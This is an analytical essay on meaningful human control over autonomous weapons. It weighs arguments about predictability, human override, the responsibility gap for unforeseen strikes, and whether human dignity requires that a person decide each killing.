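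Hua draws on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and discovered strong moves that people had never considered. Hua imagines a weapon that finds similarly surprising ways to fight. It plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians, but a supervisor finds target Y more intuitively lawful and overrides the weapon. Hua writes that striking Y would in fact kill fewer than ten civilians, but presumably meant more, since the argument works only if the override leads to more civilian deaths.

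Hua compares this position with two others. The first is Peter Margulies's standard of "dynamic diligence". It requires that a weapon be able to prompt human review in risky settings, such as a city, and that people be able to override it at any time. They don't have to intervene if the weapon would do the job as well as they would, or better. Margulies considers it an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or adds to the danger. Hua agrees, but thinks the best results may sometimes require a weapon that nobody can override.

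The second is Schuller's standard of "reasonable predictability". A person may use a weapon if they can reasonably predict that it will comply with humanitarian law, and no human needs to approve its attacks after that. They only have to predict behavior that affects compliance. Schuller considers near-certainty unattainable, but thinks a standard lower than reasonable predictability would encourage people to blame the computer for their violations. People must never delegate so much that they can no longer ensure the weapon meets the standard.

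Hua prefers this to Margulies's approach but adds two requirements. Testers should try the weapon with different operators as well as on different battlefields, because some people will trust it too much and others will override it when its choice only looks odd. Programmers should also make compliance with the law as likely as feasible, not just reasonably likely. Hua calls this "optimal predictability", which is confusing because the aim is a weapon that obeys the law more often, not one that is easier to predict.

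These arguments still require some predictability. Someone who can't guess AlphaGo Zero's next move can still predict that it will beat an amateur. Similarly, Schuller and Hua ask whether a weapon's choices will be lawful, rather than which target it will choose. This answers the question of whether control needs predictability, since people could rely on a weapon whose individual acts surprised them. But they would need very good grounds for relying on its results.

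Those grounds seem hard to find. AlphaGo Zero gets a definite result at the end of every game and can play any number of games. After a strike on X, nobody learns how many people a strike on Y would have killed, and even the count at X may be disputed for years. The ICRC objects that test results may no longer apply if the weapon has kept learning since its last test. The supervisor's override is a mistake only if the weapon's estimate is better than the supervisor's, which Hua's example assumes.

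The example also assumes that the weapon can make the legal judgement involved. Participants in a workshop that SIPRI (2023) describes gave several reasons for keeping human agency in decisions to use force, including that some rules call for judgements about context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. A program could perhaps estimate the number of deaths at each target, but whether ten deaths are excessive depends on the target's military value at that moment. The participants' doubt therefore applies even to a weapon that counts deaths perfectly.

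Margulies's standard is safer until there is evidence that human overrides do more harm than good in a particular use. It keeps the override in case the weapon makes an error, but doesn't oblige anyone to use it. That evidence might not be hard to get in defense against incoming missiles, where a person may have no time to help. Testing weapons together with their operators, as Hua proposes, would be a good way to collect it.

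### Outcomes that people foresee but can't change

Hua describes Schuller's standard as a shift towards "control as predictability". Foresight alone does not give control, since astronomers can predict eclipses but cannot control them. Schuller's standard avoids this problem because it also assumes a person who decides whether to use the weapon. How much of the control comes from that decision, and how much from the foresight?

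Predictability is not enough for control, because at least one person must also be able to affect the outcome. Suppose the brakes of an automated lorry fail at the top of a hill. An engineer watching from a control room can calculate which wall it will hit, and when, but can't stop or steer it. The lorry is out of control even though the engineer can predict the outcome.

For an army to control a drone, what the drone does has to depend on a choice that the army's own people make. Suppose an enemy hijacks the drone and truthfully announces its target. The army can predict the strike, and the enemy can still call it off, but the enemy controls the drone and the army does not.

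Knowing how a machine works and being able to stop it are not enough for control without some foresight of the effects. The button-presser in Article 36's memo, who fires a weapon when a light comes on, could refuse to press, and the arrangement is predictable in the narrow sense that the light always leads to a shot. But button-pressers don't know what the shot will hit, so they have no reason to refuse one shot rather than another. A clear picture of each target and time to think about it would give them real control without any change to the button.

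A harder case is a missile battery that fires at any aircraft crossing a border. The government that installed it sealed the controls so that nobody could switch it off, and then lost an election. The new ministers know which flights it will shoot down. They can warn airlines, but they can't change what it does, so they don't control it. Whether the battery is under human control at all depends on whether the old government's decision still counts as human control.

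Van den Boogaard and Roorda's view suggests that it might. In a passage quoted in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, they call a commander's decision to employ a weapon in a certain context "the ultimate failsafe". Kwik agrees that choosing whether to use a weapon is the most powerful form of control anyone has over it. The decision does supply what the lorry case lacked, because before launch the outcome still depends on a person. It can also make that person responsible for what follows, even after they can no longer change it.

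But a failsafe has to work when there is danger, and this one works only if the commander recognises the danger in time. A commander who has no idea what a weapon will do can't tell when to use it and when to refuse it, so the decision to deploy it amounts to the button-presser's choice on a larger scale.

The old government had both when it switched the battery on. It knew the rule the battery would follow and who was flying across the border that month, and it could have refused, so the battery was under its control for that month. But it could not foresee who would be flying there ten years later, and it had made sure that nobody could correct the mistake. It therefore did not control those later attacks, although it may well be to blame for them.

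A free decision and a good forecast can together be enough for control, as long as the forecast stays reliable until the weapon strikes. Suppose a commander fires a missile at an empty bridge after checking the road on both sides, and a bus breaks down on the bridge ten seconds before impact. An observer sees this but can't stop the missile. The outcome is certain by then and nobody controls it, but most people would accept that the commander controlled the attack and that hitting the bus was an accident. If the missile had circled for two hours before striking, they would ask why nobody could call it off.

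## Whether the other elements matter for reasons besides predictability

A commander who decides freely and predicts an attack well may control it, yet the lists of elements include further requirements. If the other elements matter only because they make a weapon predictable, they should no longer matter once people can predict it by some other means.

Suppose that before each launch of a loitering munition, a screen shows the commander what the munition will hit, when, and whom it will kill or injure. The screen is always right, but nobody knows how it works. The commander then has complete predictability without needing any other element to produce it.

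No real weapon has such a screen, so an element that would be useless to someone who had one may still be essential in practice. But if people would still want an element even with the screen, it must have some purpose besides prediction, even if it also helps them make predictions. The test matters most for supervision, accountability and ethics, which Musco Eklund's examples don't cover.

### What people would still want with a perfect forecast

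Understanding the weapon would lose most of its value, because the commander could decide whether to launch without knowing how the munition's classifier works or how often it makes mistakes. Engineers would still need that knowledge to improve the classifier. Anyone who had to explain a strike to a victim's family would need it too, because the screen shows that the munition will hit a lorry but not why.

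The commander would still have to understand the surroundings. If four men beside the lorry will die, the commander needs to know whether it carries rockets or food, and how much its loss would hurt the enemy. Even with the cargo listed on a screen, the commander would have to judge whether the military gain justified the deaths, which is not a matter of prediction.

Human rights law requires further judgements. Musco Eklund notes that the European Convention on Human Rights allows lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary for a purpose such as defending someone from unlawful violence, though states can make an exception for lawful acts of war. She concludes that control includes the ability to work out which body of law applies. Even if officers are certain that a police drone will kill an armed man, they still have to ask whether they could arrest him instead.

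Context control would also keep much of its value, because limits on a mission's area, time and targets reduce harm as well as uncertainty, and the screen would remove only the need to reduce uncertainty. If the screen showed that the munition would hit a school bus, the commander would still have to cancel the mission or change those limits to protect the children on board.

Supervision would matter less if the commander could see the outcome in advance. Suppose a screen shows that a launcher crew will surrender at 2:20 and that the munition will strike them a minute later. The commander can set the mission to end at 2:19, so an abort button would add nothing. The button would help if the munition were also going to destroy another launcher in the same field at the same moment, since an operator could stop one strike and allow the other. It would also help if the commander's own orders changed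 after launch, for example because of a ceasefire.

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) gives another reason to keep a person close to the attack: people can refuse to kill. Soldiers have often held their fire despite orders, and pity or mercy can be a good reason to spare someone whom the law allows them to shoot. A weapon that nobody can recall removes that chance. But a commander with a perfect forecast would know exactly who would die and could show mercy before launch. Leveringhaus's argument therefore depends partly on unpredictability, although a commander may be less moved by a name on a screen than by the sight of a frightened man. He also accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human agency.

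Accountability would matter just as much if a weapon's effects were fully predictable. A commander who reads that a munition will kill forty villagers, and launches it for that reason, knowingly commits a crime. The prediction on the screen would make the crime easier to prove, but somebody would still have to investigate it and try the commander.

### Whether foresight closes the responsibility gap

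Kwik's argument that accountability results from the earlier steps is a reply to the responsibility gap, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. If a machine keeps learning, its makers and operators can no longer predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them for its actions. Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in 2007. Robillard (2017) points out in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that this is a stronger objection than worries about proliferation or abuse by states, because it would make using the weapons wrong in principle.

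Whether a person is to blame for a harm generally depends on what they knew or intended and on whether their acts led to it. According to *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, people who believe in a responsibility gap think nobody meets both the mental and the causal condition. The programmer may know the weapon well but acted long before the strike, while the commander acted much closer to it but can claim not to have foreseen what the weapon did.

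Kwik replies that a deployer who has gone through the earlier steps meets both the mental and the causal conditions. Awareness and predictability satisfy the mental condition, because someone who knew the weapon, the area and the likely effects can't plead ignorance. Weaponeering and context control satisfy the causal condition, because choosing the weapon and setting its limits are human acts that lead to the harm, even if the weapon selects the target by itself.

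Kwik illustrates this with a reckless deployer who knows the weapon is wrong for the area and uses it anyway. Other commanders are harder to judge. The table below uses the farming valley example again, in which tight limits and a night flight cut the chance of hitting a farm vehicle to about 1 per cent.

| Commander | Foresight | At fault? | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless: launches over the whole valley by day, knowing the risk | Yes | Yes | The commander |
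| Careless: never reads the test report | No, but could easily have had it | Yes | The commander morally, but perhaps not for a war crime |
| Unlucky: takes every precaution, accepts the 1 per cent risk and hits a farmer | Of the risk, but not of this death | No | Nobody, if the risk was acceptable |
| Surprised: takes every precaution, but the software attacks an ambulance because of an error that no test revealed | No | No | Nobody, unless a designer or tester was careless |

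Kwik's argument works for the reckless commander. It also helps with the careless commander, because a clear list of what deployers must know makes it harder to excuse not knowing it. But it doesn't cover the unlucky or the surprised commander. Kwik writes that if a deployer has properly implemented the earlier facets, "accountability follows naturally". Yet such a deployer hasn't committed any of the wrongful acts that Kwik relies on to establish the causal part of blame.

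The problem of the unlucky commander also arises with conventional weapons. A gunner can kill a farmer in a lawful attack, and most people would call the death a tragedy without thinking that anyone had escaped blame. The commander may still owe the family an explanation. Baum and colleagues make a similar argument about people who delegate work to AI agents.

However, an accident that is unlikely on any one mission can be almost certain over many missions. If an army flies 500 such missions, the chance of hitting at least one farm vehicle is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent, and the army should expect about five accidents. Each commander can truthfully say that an accident was very unlikely, but the general who approved a 1 per cent risk for all 500 missions can't, and has to justify the five expected accidents. Part of what looks like a responsibility gap is therefore responsibility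 that belongs higher in the chain of command.

The ambulance case is a more serious problem. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, discuss cases in which a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it. International criminal law requires intent or knowledge, and the commander in these cases has neither. The engineers and reviewers can reply that nobody could have tested the weapon against every battlefield, so there may be nobody who is criminally responsible.

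Amoroso and Tamburrini trace this problem to the limits of prediction. They draw on a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if two things are true of some order that the commander can give:

- If the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the commander didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in them.

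The outcome can be a probability, so a 1 per cent risk doesn't rule out control. But the commander must also be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one he or she has in mind. That confidence is hard to justify for a weapon such as Israel's Harpy NG, which can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours, because the enemy may move a radar next to a school in that time.

Leveringhaus thinks the people who deploy such weapons bear more responsibility than the gap argument implies. They can't foresee the particular error, but they know that autonomous weapons do unforeseen things, and they impose that risk on civilians anyway. He considers this reckless, with few exceptions, such as deployment in very remote places. He therefore closes the gap by denying that the surprised commander was careful. His argument is convincing for a weapon with a record of erratic behaviour, but less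 so for one that has passed thousands of realistic tests, because any weapon may have an undiscovered fault.

Much therefore depends on how much care is enough. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) holds that the relevant question is when commanders must take greater care, rather than the technology itself. A stricter standard of care would leave fewer blameless accidents, but eliminating them would mean blaming people for what they couldn't have known.

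Leveringhaus adds that states can pay for wrongful harm. The United States compensated the victims of Robert Bales, a soldier who shot Afghan civilians, even though he had left his base without authorisation and acted outside the chain of command. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that compensation can't replace punishment, because it repairs harm but doesn't declare, as a criminal conviction does, that someone has wronged the international community. This seems right, so a state can compensate the ambulance driver's family and still leave a gap in criminal responsibility.

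Somebody could also volunteer before launch to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does. The victims would know whom to ask for an explanation, and the volunteer would have a strong reason to be careful. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty, and a junior officer may not feel free to refuse.

With the perfect forecast, the surprised commander would have seen the ambulance on the screen and would plainly have been culpable for launching anyway. This supports Kwik's view that predictability comes first and makes fair blame possible. But Kwik assumes that the deployer can predict what the weapon will do, so the framework can't show that the responsibility gap closes when nobody can.

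### Three roles for human operators

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people must keep three roles, each based on a separate moral duty. They don't derive control from one overall goal.

- As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. This follows from the duty to protect civilians.
- As an "accountability attractor", a person is in a position to bear criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. This follows from the duty to preserve individual responsibility for war crimes.
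- As a "moral agency enactor", a person ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. This follows from the duty to respect human dignity, which soldiers have as well as civilians.

They call a form of control "principled" only if it always fulfils all three. By this definition, control isn't principled if no one could stand trial, even if the person in control is good at catching errors.

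The need for a fail-safe actor depends most on unpredictability. Amoroso and Tamburrini justify this role by pointing to image classifiers that have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. People can easily spot such errors, but even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do on average could make them. If the commander knew every error in advance, they could avoid them before launch, and nobody would need to stand by to catch them.

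It would be easier to identify who is accountable, since the person who launched the munition would have known everything that mattered. Armies would still need to keep records and decide who had the authority to launch. Whether the screen would also ensure that a human moral agent made the decision to use force depends on what human dignity requires.

### Dignity

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarises the dignity argument as the view that it matters how people die, not only whether they do. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful executions, said that people that machines target "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". He also objected that such weapons use force without enough deliberate human choice and can't consider whether force could be avoided.

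Sparrow bases a similar argument on respect between people. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than its critics have acknowledged, but he still finds something wrong with such targeting. In a passage that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, he says that even in war people must acknowledge the personhood of those they deal with. When an autonomous weapon attacks, in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die, and Sparrow finds this absence of human intention deeply disrespectful.

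A perfect forecast would answer much of the dignity objection. If the commander knows that the munition will kill a particular soldier, considers whether he should die and then launches it, a person has decided to kill him. An ordinary forecast predicts only the type of target that will be hit, so predictability can serve dignity only if the forecast also identifies individuals. Even then, the munition would find the soldier by matching sensor readings to a profile, and people who consider that process degrading in itself would still object.

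The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that neither a lion hunting its prey nor a robot following its algorithms is disrespectful. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this reduces a decision about a human life to checking whether the target is legitimate. A simpler answer is that people launch the weapon, whereas nobody sends a lion to hunt, so if an autonomous attack is disrespectful, the disrespect comes from the people who launched it.

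Leveringhaus has a better reply. He separates the commander's decision to attack enemy soldiers from the machine's selection of one soldier rather than another, and compares that selection to the effect of a mortar shell. A gunner fires towards enemy positions, and the shell kills whoever happens to be there. Nobody may ever know why one man died and the man beside him lived. If this doesn't violate the dead man's dignity, Leveringhaus sees no reason why the machine's selection would. He also argues that the problem can't be that a machine doesn't value life, because it is hard to believe that the NATO pilots who bombed from 15,000 feet over Kosovo were thinking mainly about the value of their unseen targets' lives.

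Leveringhaus's comparison with mortars makes it hard to maintain that autonomous weapons are uniquely undignified. But the comparison is closest for weapons that strike soon after launch. A mortar gunner chooses a place and a moment, and can stop firing when the enemy surrenders, while a munition that searches for targets for hours may kill someone nobody would still choose to kill. Leveringhaus also concedes that his comparison could count against mortars instead of in favour of autonomous weapons. Dignity is therefore a disputed reason for human control, but it doesn't reduce to predictability.

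### One goal, a chain of goals or several

Neither predictability nor fidelity to intent can be all that people want from control, because the commander who foresaw the deaths of forty villagers had a perfectly predictable weapon that carried out his or her intent. Still, if predictability were the single final goal of the elements, that would explain why so many states and organisations ask for it while disagreeing about much else. It would also give commanders one standard for deciding whether they had done enough. Musco Eklund reports that the United States considers predictability and reliability the key to lawful use, because they ensure that a weapon will "effectuate human intent".

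Kwik instead proposes a chain that leads through predictability to accountability. The surprised commander is good evidence for the link between the last two, because the commander could not fairly be blamed for what they could not foresee. Accountability can also improve predictability. If commanders know that they will face consequences, as Article 36 wants, they have a reason to read the test report.

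Predictability helps protect civilians directly, as well as through accountability. Even if a court fairly convicted the right person after every unlawful strike, people would still want fewer unlawful strikes. They would want commanders to predict such strikes to prevent them, and not only to make convictions possible.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's three duties suggest several independent goals. This structure is supported by the fact that fulfilling any two of the duties leaves a reason to want the third. For example, an army might protect civilians very well and always have someone to put on trial, but kill enemy soldiers in a way many people find degrading. But independent goals can conflict. If a human decision about each target led to more civilian deaths, as in Hua's imagined case, an army would have to choose between protecting civilians and having a person decide who dies. Amoroso and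 Tamburrini would presumably forbid a weapon that forced this choice, while someone who put civilian lives first might use it.

Different goals can also require people in different places. Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that humans can control AI in various ways, and that policies for reducing AI's risks need a careful taxonomy of these forms of control. To protect civilians, an army should put people wherever they prevent the most errors, which may be on the test range. For accountability, it needs someone with enough knowledge and authority to answer for the attack. Dignity may require a person to decide about each person targeted, shortly before the strike.

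The choice of structure matters more for some targets than for others. For a munition that destroys unmanned radars on an empty coast, an army that cared only about predictability would do nearly everything that an army with all three goals would. The difference is largest for a weapon that targets people, because a commander could forecast the attack correctly and answer for it in court without having decided that any particular person should die.
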